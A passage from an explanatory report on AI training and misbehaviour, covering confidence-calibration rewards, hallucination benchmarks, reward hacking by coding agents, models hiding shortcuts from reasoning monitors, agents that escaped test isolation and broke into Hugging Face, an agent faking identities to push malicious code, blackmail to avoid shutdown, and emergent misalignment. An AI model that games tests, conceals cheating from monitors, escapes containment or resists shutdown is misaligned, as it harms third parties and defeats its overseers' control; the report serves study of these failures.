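where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wang and colleagues credit the method to Mehul Damani and colleagues, who called it RLCR. The first term pays for being right, and the second deducts the square of the distance between what the model claimed and what happened. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 loses only 0.01. A wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.81.

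Suppose the model has an even chance of being right. If it claims 0.9, it loses 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41 on average. If it claims 0.5, it loses 0.25 whichever way the answer turns out. Bluffing therefore costs it 0.16 per question. More generally, if p is the true chance of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also gains by being right more often.

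The formula is closely related to the exams that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which each question states the penalty for a wrong answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that rewards of this type amount to an average over many such exams with different penalties. In each exam, the model answers only if its stated confidence is above the break-even point for that penalty. A developer that trains this way doesn't have to choose one penalty in advance and can decide afterwards how sure the model must be before it answers, perhaps 50 percent for film trivia and 95 percent for drug doses.

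Small changes to the formula can make it fail. Without the first term, a model can avoid any loss by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating a confidence of zero. Tan and colleagues tried this on a small Qwen model, and its accuracy fell to almost nothing. Doubling the deduction is subtler, because it makes the model better off giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right then earns p × (2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. On questions about a set of documents, some of which the researchers had removed, the model's accuracy on the hard questions dropped from 21 percent to about 10, and in some cases it had learned to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence. It gave up almost entirely on one maths set but hardly changed on another. Under the original formula, accuracy stayed close to what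 a reward for correctness alone had produced.

The same team provides the most direct evidence that developers can adjust how overconfident a model is. Before training, they ranked eight reward formulas by how lightly each one punishes claiming too much compared with claiming too little. The formula that rewards only correctness was at the overconfident end. They then trained three small models from two companies, and the results broadly followed the predicted order. Models trained with formulas at the overconfident end claimed more than they could deliver, and those further along the ranking claimed less. The one exception was a run in which badly formatted answers distorted the scores.

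### What the training achieved and where it failed

Wang and colleagues give the fullest comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths and tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight tests in other areas, such as trivia and reading comprehension. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy, maths | Calibration error, maths | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
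| None (model as released) | 59.3 | 34.4 | 45.4 | 46.9 |
| Reward for correctness alone | 64.2 | 31.5 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Reward for honest confidence | 65.3 | 14.5 | 44.0 | 31.2 |
| The same, after a preparatory stage | 67.2 | 8.6 | 45.7 | 18.2 |

The new reward halved the calibration error on maths without reducing accuracy. It reduced the error much less on the unfamiliar tests, where a gap of 31 points would still mislead anyone who relied on the model's stated confidence.

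Overconfidence is hard to train away partly because models rarely report low confidence. Before training with the new reward, the models reported confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of responses, including the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning works only on what a model produces, so a model that rarely reports low confidence has few chances to learn when doing so would earn a higher reward. After the training, Qwen3-8B still mostly reported a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

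The preparatory stage deals with this by giving the model examples of low confidence. The researchers had the model attempt each training question 50 times. They labelled each attempt with a confidence halfway between the share of attempts that succeeded and the result of that attempt (1 or 0). If 20 of the 50 attempts were right, a right one got 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The model then learned to imitate these labels, using equal numbers of examples from every confidence level. It also learned to imitate the reasoning in right answers, but not in wrong ones, so that learning to give its mistakes low confidence wouldn't also teach it to repeat them.

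Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the reward for honest confidence cut their measure of overconfidence from 0.510 to 0.214, but accuracy fell from 40.0 to 32.8 percent. The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to about two problems, though accuracy on a coding test also fell by five points. They argue that raising accuracy conflicts with reducing overconfidence when a model is already overconfident, because training that makes right answers more likely also raises the model's confidence.

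Their own method keeps the two rewards separate. The model writes its solution first and then states its confidence as a number. Whether the answer is right affects only the training of the solution, and how well the confidence matches the answer's correctness affects only the training of the number. With this method, accuracy was 41.6 percent and overconfidence was 0.212. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from a particular way of combining the rewards, and developers can avoid it.

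Developers can make a model's confidence more reliable without further reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues, who work at Amazon, took Qwen3-4B after its reinforcement learning and gave it another round of imitation training, partly on its own correct solutions and partly on judging whether its answers were right. Calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and average accuracy rose from 78 to 82 percent. This can also save money, because a chatbot with reliable confidence can search for documents only when it is unsure. In one test, the retrained model searched on 58 percent of the questions and got 95 percent of the benefit of searching on all of them.

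DeVilling points out that none of this tells users how sure the model is. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated and 70 percent sure of each answer, a user who reads only "The answer is X" can't tell that three in ten are wrong. The developer still has to show the user that number or equivalent words.

These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and questions with clear right answers. They show that workable methods exist, but tests of released models are needed to find out whether similar methods work at full scale.

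### Released models in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It began with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The models answer from memory, without a web search. Their instructions are to say when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer."

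Another model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Two models could each get 60 of 100 questions right but have different rates. A model that gives false answers to 30 of the other 40 has a rate of 75 percent, while one that gives 10 false answers and admits ignorance on the other 30 has a rate of 25 percent. The rate covers only questions the model didn't get right, so it differs from the chance that any given answer is false, though the two are easily confused. A model that got 95 questions right and gave false answers to the other five would have a rate of 100 percent, even though only one in 20 of its answers was false. Artificial Analysis therefore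 also reports accuracy and a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39 percent of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Some hallucination rates changed a lot (Gemini 4 Argon's fell from 15 to 4 percent) while others barely changed, so only results from the same version of the test are comparable.

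The table combines figures from the original paper with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon*, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (all 2026). The wrong-answer column and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
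| GPT-6 Astra (max) | Original | 63% | 19% | 51% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Original | 50% | 8% | 15% | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Revised | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Revised | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Revised | about 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Revised | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |

On the revised questions, then, the rates of leading models run from 4 percent to more than half. Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, has the highest accuracy and the highest net score of any model, but when it lacks the right answer it is more likely than not to give a wrong one. (Because the published scores are rounded, its true rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 63 percent.)

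Accuracy and hallucination rates do not always improve together across a company's successive models. Both improved at OpenAI between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, with other releases in between, as accuracy rose from 39 to 63 percent and the hallucination rate fell from 81 to 51 percent. At Google, Argon's accuracy on the original questions was 5 points lower than that of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Carbon, released within a month of Argon, was 10 points more accurate than Argon on the revised questions, but its hallucination rate was 11 percent, up from Argon's 4 percent. Anthropic's models have become much more accurate without a drop in their hallucination rate. Claude 4.1 Opus led the first ranking with 36 percent accuracy and a hallucination rate of about 49 percent, which was low at the time. Opus 5.5 is far more accurate, on harder questions, and its hallucination rate is 50 percent.

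This rate is an imperfect comparison between models because it covers only the questions each model failed, and these differ between models. For Fable, they are the hardest fifth of the test. When a model fails an obscure question, it might be more or less likely to give a confident wrong answer than when it fails an ordinary one.

### How far the rates reflect a choice

The easiest way for a model to get a low rate of confident wrong answers is to refuse to answer. Jackson and colleagues note that a program that declined every question would have come fourth in their first ranking, with a net score of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards that presumably knows little, has one of the lowest rates on the revised test, at 8 percent.

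Argon answers only about half the questions and refuses the rest. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 96 percent of the answers it did give were right, compared with 87 percent for Fable and 79 percent for Opus 5.5. If Argon refused at random, it would have to be able to answer about 96 percent of all the questions correctly, far more than any other model. Its refusals must instead fall mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Argon, a leading commercial model, therefore has the ability that the experiments on small models were meant to train.

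That is good evidence that the technology doesn't force a rate of 50 percent on developers, but weaker evidence about what any particular company decided. The test measures results, so it can't show whether a low rate came from a training reward, a filter or different training data. Companies seldom publish the weights in their rewards, and Artificial Analysis does not explain how Google achieved Argon's rate. A low rate might even be a by-product of work on something else. However, part of the rate is adjustable after training. Users or developers select the reasoning effort, and Artificial Analysis measured 4 percent for Carbon at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort.

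A company could also argue that a high rate is justified. Out of 100 questions, Fable answers 31 more correctly than Argon and about 10 more wrongly. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Fable is clearly the better model. Argon is better if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. But most companies sell one chatbot both to people for whom errors are that harmful and to people for whom they aren't, and they rarely tell users how sure the model had to be before it answered.

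Ordinary users may also see more bluffing than occurred in the test, because every model in it was explicitly told to admit ignorance, and few people include that instruction in their questions. On the other hand, many chatbots can look things up, which may reduce bluffing. Because the model had been told to admit ignorance, the 50 percent rate can't be explained by a lack of instructions not to guess.

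### Whether the leaderboard changed what companies optimise

Kalai and colleagues blamed leaderboards that give no credit for "I don't know", so a prominent leaderboard that deducts points for errors is a test of their theory. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score. In November 2025 its ten components included Humanity's Last Exam and others that reward guessing, but not AA-Omniscience, which deducts points for errors. By October 2026 AA-Omniscience was one of nine components. Artificial Analysis attributed Argon's gains on the index partly to its lower hallucination rate, so by then a company could improve its model's ranking by making the model guess less.

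The timing of the rise in net scores fits the theory, but most of such a rise can come from greater knowledge, which companies would have wanted anyway. The best net score on the original questions was 4.8 in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 43 ten months later. Astra's net score is about 54 points higher than GPT-5's. If Astra had kept GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81 percent, its greater knowledge alone would have raised the score by about 43 points. Only the other 11 points come from its lower hallucination rate. Companies also had other reasons to reduce false answers, such as customer complaints, and there is no public evidence that any of them changed its training because of the index.

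The index doesn't strongly encourage caution either. Because an error loses only one point, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. For every 100 questions, Carbon's extra answers included 10 that were right and about 3 that were wrong, so they raised its score. On the original questions, Argon and Astra finished one point apart, although Astra gave more than twice as many wrong answers. Both companies could see the scoring rule, which gave almost the same score to a model that usually admits when it doesn't know and one that answers anyway half the time.

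## Agents that cheat on their tasks

A chatbot that guesses on a test can earn points for answers it doesn't know. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running programs, editing files and using websites, which gives it more ways to earn points it doesn't deserve. It might look up the answer key or tamper with the program that marks its work. This is also reward hacking, because the agent raises its score without doing the task.

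According to *Why do models task game*, models that cheat more on agent tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. A general tendency to bluff could explain this, but so could the developers' priorities.

### Full marks without the work

Suppose a developer is training a model to write programs. One task is to write a function that takes a year and returns the date in November on which Americans vote. Three tests check that it returns 5 for 2024, 3 for 2026 and 7 for 2028. The model could write a program that calculates the Tuesday after the first Monday, or it could cheat by writing three lines that each return the expected answer for one of the tested years. Both programs pass every test and earn the full reward, even though the second is useless for 2030, which the tests don't cover.

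Programmers call it special-casing when code checks for a particular input and returns a preset answer. If one of the tests is wrong, special-casing is the only way to pass every test. For example, if the test for the input 2026 wrongly expects 4, every correct program fails it.

Reinforcement learning can turn a rare cheat into a habit. In a simplified version, the model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task and then learns to imitate the ones that passed. Say it cheats in 10 attempts, which all pass, and tries honestly in the other 990, of which one in ten passes. That makes 10 successful cheats and 99 honest successes. Cheats were 1 percent of the attempts, but they are 9 percent of what the model now imitates. In each round, the odds of cheating change as follows:

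new odds = old odds × (pass rate of cheats / pass rate of honest attempts)

The table tracks the share of attempts that involve cheating, first for this hard task and then for an easy one that nine in ten honest attempts pass.

| Round | Share of cheats, hard task | Share of cheats, easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 9% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 91% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 99% | 1.5% |

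On the easy task, cheating would take 44 rounds to make up half of all attempts. On a task with a faulty test, honest attempts never pass, so if just one of the 1,000 attempts cheats, it is the only one to imitate.

Real training moves in smaller steps, and the model usually gets better at honest work as it trains, which reduces the advantage of cheating. A developer can also remove that advantage with hidden tests, such as one for the year 2030. But the developer has to think of the cheat first, which is hard to do for every task in a large training run.

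*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a range of openly available models learned to cheat consistently across different training settings. Whether learned cheating leads to wider misbehaviour is less clear, as *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* explains. It is also harder to predict how fast a cheat will spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposed a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common in training, and noted that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject. So until recently, developers could know which traits training would favour, but had little means of predicting how strongly.

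### A penalty for the wrong thing

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to this written reasoning.

In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often words connected with hacking appeared in its reasoning, fell by 61 percent. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

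If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, silent cheating roughly quadrupled. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The number it did mention fell only from 89 to about 80. The 61 percent drop in wording would have made the training look very successful.

The penalty was almost certainly the cause. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant.

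This behaviour was an accident. Nobody at Google asked for it, and a model that hides its shortcuts is of no use to the company, which avoids penalising reasoning for this reason. But the rewards made the effect predictable. Suppose a shortcut earns one point and loses half a point if the reasoning mentions it. An open shortcut then earns 0.5 and a silent one still earns 1, while an honest attempt that passes one time in ten still earns 0.1 on average. The penalty therefore favours hiding a shortcut over admitting it, and does little to encourage honest attempts. Training also had plenty of silent shortcuts to reinforce, because one in nine was silent from the start.

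OpenAI researchers had also published the same effect in 2025, as Vaid recounts in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). They made the verdict of a monitor that read the agents' reasoning part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. So anyone who knew where Google's penalty applied could have predicted its effect, and Google's mistake was not knowing where it applied.

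However, leaving a model's reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it will be honest. Vaid cites a 2026 experiment in which penalties on a model's final actions alone also led to concealment. In the study of openly available models, a common technique for keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself had a similar result. The model cheated while its reasoning described a sincere attempt to solve the problem.

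### How one cheat leads to others

Training is only part of the explanation, because the same model can cheat rarely in one setting and nearly always in another. Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out why. He registered his predictions in advance. The agents used five models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and four-fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

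Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, such as 4 for 2026 in the election function. The instructions prohibited special-casing and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent therefore either submitted correct code that failed the test or reported the problem.

In most of the experiments, the agents worked in teams. Each agent could open a file showing the code its teammates had submitted, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several of the experiments.

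| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the file | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the file | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| In a team, with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

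The reviewer in the last row rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw the cheats still cheated.

Developers can learn the most from the second row. The added sentence only describes how the marking works, and the instructions still banned special-casing. An organisation could easily include such a sentence without meaning to encourage cheating. The agents, like Kerr's insurance clerks, followed what the system accepted more closely than what the rules allowed.

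Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may work as permission, and agents often cited it in their reasoning. The teammate's code may also give agents a method that works on a problem where every honest solution fails. Both probably contribute. Changing only the label made a large difference, which supports the first explanation, but most agents also copied cheats that the file marked as rejected.

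Cheating could also spread across a large group. Vaid planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Over the next four rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12 percent. Warnings worked much less well when the system had labelled a cheat as accepted. Despite the warning, 82 percent of agents then cheated, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

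Cheating did not always carry over to the next problem. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

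Claude Opus 5.5, the Anthropic model, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A developer can evidently train a model to resist this kind of pressure, at least on these problems. This result doesn't justify crediting Anthropic in general, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. His own experiments were also narrow, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most of them.

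### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into another company while trying to pass a test. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The main one was a research model that it did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into practice software and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. It left out the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do.

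OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that from July 8, agents that were stuck on their tasks found ways to exchange messages and get onto the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI noticed something unusual on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

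Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part, but more than half of those that found the message board did.

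Judging by their written reasoning, the agents' motive was to find out how the test was scored. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about this check, and much less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the flags the agents already had would have earned full marks without the break-in.

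The investigators had access to raw reasoning from about 1,300 agents, which is unusually good evidence, but they had to rely heavily on AI models to read it all. They did not examine how OpenAI had trained the agents.

### Fake identities on GitHub

A few weeks later the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before their release, reported that some agents under test had carried out "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations" (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *'Going rogue'*). In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The Institute also found that an OpenAI model had taken "unsanctioned" actions.

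The Institute said that nobody had specifically prompted the agents to deceive anyone, and that this was the first time such risks had shown up so clearly in the real world. So the behaviour in OpenAI's test can also occur with other companies' models and in other set-ups.

### Whether the agents "went rogue"

People had argued about how to describe such behaviour since at least 2025, when testers reported that models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. The scenarios were staged, with an invented company and invented people. Ars Technica objected that the results showed human engineering failures, not machine rebellion, because people had trained the models and then written a story that led them towards blackmail. The testers had acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial, and saw them as a way to find problems before they occurred in real use. A follow-up,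 *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), describes four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Ars Technica made a good point about staged tests: if the writer of a scenario supplies both the motive and the opportunity, the result is little evidence of how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere. Such a test does show what the model may do when those circumstances arise. In 2026, agents attacked real companies and pressured a real maintainer in situations nobody had scripted, which weakens the complaint that the behaviour is a product of staging. The criticism of the engineering is no weaker, because engineers had still chosen the training, the tasks and the safeguards.

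The agents that broke into Hugging Face were commonly described as having "gone rogue", including in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), which reported OpenAI's announcement. The description is only partly accurate, because a rogue normally abandons the aims of the people in charge, and these agents were trying to score well on the test that OpenAI had given them. About a fifth of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were from that fifth. An agent with plans of its own would have had no particular reason to wait for an impossible task. The description does fit some of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says that no human directed the attack, and the agents' reasoning contains remarks that it was probably unauthorised. Some agents also dropped their own tasks and collected passwords and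 access for the group.

The attack is serious even if we reject the word. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* says that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that it was a major warning shot. Neither view requires the agents to have had an agenda, because a system that attacks other people's computers in pursuit of a test score is dangerous without one.

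Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, takes the opposite view, saying that the agents in the Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed adds that talk of rogue machines is convenient for the companies because it hides human responsibility. Ward (2026) makes a similar argument in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, citing an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 had to beat a chess program it could not beat fairly. The model hacked the game in 88 percent of its runs. Ward comments that "nothing malfunctioned", since the model pursued the objective it had.

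Taken literally, Seth's description doesn't fit the evidence on OpenAI's agents or Vaid's. Vaid's instructions prohibited the cheating that most agents then copied. In OpenAI's test, one agent noted in its reasoning that its task was to attack the practice software, not Hugging Face. It paused until another agent posted "GO", took this as authorisation and carried on, though no person had told it to. The description is closer to the truth if "told" covers everything the developer set up, including a goal the agents sometimes couldn't reach and a great deal of time to pursue it, but that reading doesn't distinguish what OpenAI asked for from what it failed to prevent.

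The computer scientist Cal Newport blames that failure in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* In such an agent, a program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and repeats the process, for days if nobody stops it. Newport argues that language models produce plausible text, and that a plausible plan may be one no sensible person would approve. A junior engineer asked to hack a test server would understand that stealing the answers defeats the purpose. Newport compares the arrangement to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog, and calls it "spectacularly negligent" to let such an agent run unwatched.

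Newport is persuasive about the lack of supervision. His explanation of the agents' behaviour is weaker, because it predicts erratic agents and these were fairly consistent. They turned to the message board mostly when a task was impossible, and more often the longer OpenAI let them work. Newport also thinks that post-training is too crude to teach a model complicated norms. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 obeyed the rule throughout Vaid's experiments, and OpenAI found that its research model was over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. Newport proposes building agents that, like Tesla's self-driving cars and the protein-folding program AlphaFold, don't rely on language models for their plans. One of his readers objected that the companies behind those systems also develop language models, and could easily have used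 the other methods for agents if they worked as well.

### What training had taught

OpenAI says training played a large part in this behaviour. When the company reviewed the research model's training, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer system and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during one of the runs. It also found cases where training had rewarded such behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and got a high score. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time but had no proper way to set it. It took control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward.

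The second example has the same problem as the faulty test. Honest attempts could not succeed, so the only successful attempts were cheats, and training reinforced them. OpenAI says that it tries to repair such tasks but can't find them all at the scale of its training. It adds that a clever shortcut is sometimes what a user wants, which makes it hard to separate shortcuts from cheating. Both difficulties are real, but neither applies to copying a program that the agent was supposed to do without.

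This account fits the facts better than the other two. It explains why the agents treated a hard task as a reason to search their surroundings, and why they kept asking how the scorer worked. The evidence is still only a correlation, and OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a stronger test, in which researchers would remove parts of the training data, train again and see whether the behaviour disappears. Nobody has published the results of such a test for this model. Such training also doesn't have the same effect on every model. Apollo Research and OpenAI had developed a way to detect whether a model comes to favour whatever its grader likes. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied it to Olmo 3, an open model, and found that reinforcement learning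 had produced no such effect.

Training cannot be the whole cause either. Vaid did no training, yet agents that otherwise rarely cheated nearly always did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The message board at OpenAI may have worked like his shared file, since it offered a method and the apparent approval of other agents. Still, some agents read the board, called the attack unethical in their reasoning and left.

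### What OpenAI knew before the attack

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. The attack embarrassed the company, interrupted its research and led California to sue it. Some observers still suspected that OpenAI enjoyed the attention. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His criticism concerns how OpenAI presented the attack and doesn't suggest that the company planned it.

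OpenAI had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an internal service to communicate. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the service had broken down, staff found that agents had taken it over. They closed the gaps they knew of, and testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July alarm did not grasp the message board's significance.

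OpenAI also had a workable alternative in the monitors that read its models' reasoning, which it already used on most of its internal coding agents but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Measuring hacking ability required leaving out filters that block hacking, but it didn't require leaving out monitors that only watch, because they would not have changed the result.

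By the *Model Penal Code*'s definitions, OpenAI was at least negligent. The June 27 decision comes closer to recklessness, because the people who made it knew that agents had found a way around their isolation. But they may have thought the trouble would stay inside the company, in which case they did not consciously accept a risk to anyone else.

After July 19, OpenAI acted as one would expect after a mistake. It locked away the research model, paused some of its training and let outsiders investigate. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say tighter security may not be enough by itself, and OpenAI is also changing what it rewards. New graders reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help. Under these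 graders, an agent given the faulty election test could earn its reward by pointing out that Americans vote on November 3.

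## Broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow task

OpenAI's agents cheated after training that had rewarded cheating, but in some experiments the harmful behaviour doesn't resemble what the model was trained to do. Researchers train a model to do one thing badly, such as writing unsafe code, and it starts praising Nazis or recommending murder in conversations that have nothing to do with code. They call this emergent misalignment, and it is more plausibly unintended than any of the earlier cases.

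### Six thousand flawed answers

Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, made the discovery by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, the researchers had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which hackers can exploit, and then asked it to rate itself out of 100. It gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment, or fit with human values. To check whether something really was wrong, the researchers asked for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. But it gave alarming answers to harmless questions. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, the model suggested poisoning him.

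*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the full experiment. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by code with a security flaw and no mention of the flaw. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers then repeatedly asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The trained model gave harmful answers 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. After the same training, the share of harmful answers was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

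The researchers had selected those eight questions, and on a larger set the rate was 5.9 percent. A *Nature* referee also pointed out in the journal's *Peer Review File* that in the first version of the paper, every model except GPT-4o scored about 3 percent or less on the questions fixed in advance.

The comparisons with other models are more informative than the rates, because any further training might have damaged GPT-4o. A model that the researchers trained in the same way on secure code did not turn malicious, so neither code nor extra training was the cause. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests helped users who asked for something harmful but did not show the same malice in reply to harmless questions. The insecure-code model usually refused harmful requests but gave malicious answers to some harmless questions, so its training had not simply taught it to stop refusing.

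The most important control kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for code with security flaws, for instance to teach a class. The broad misbehaviour did not appear, which means the flaws alone can't explain it. An assistant that slips unsafe code to an unsuspecting user is acting like a saboteur, but giving a teacher the example they asked for is helpful. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent in the data mattered more than the code itself.

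A referee objected that this treats the model too much like a person, because words about teaching might simply be a strong sign of a harmless context, without the model "perceiving" anyone's intent. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but the same flawed code can still be safe or dangerous to train on, depending on the request that comes before it.

Training on data without code can also cause broad misbehaviour. The researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers, and its continuations included many numbers such as 666 and 911. The researchers then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on about 15,000 of these sequences. GPT-4o began to give harmful answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data. Training on numbers from a model that wasn't given the instruction had almost no such effect.

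### The villain in the training text

The leading explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate malicious characters as well as helpful ones. A malicious character is more likely to give unsuspecting users unsafe code, so training on such code strengthens the model's tendency to imitate malicious characters, which also affects its answers on other subjects.

A simplified calculation shows why the request matters. Treat the model as uncertain about which of two characters it is imitating. Each training example then changes the odds that the character is malicious:

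new odds = old odds × (chance that a malicious character gives this answer / chance that a helpful one does)
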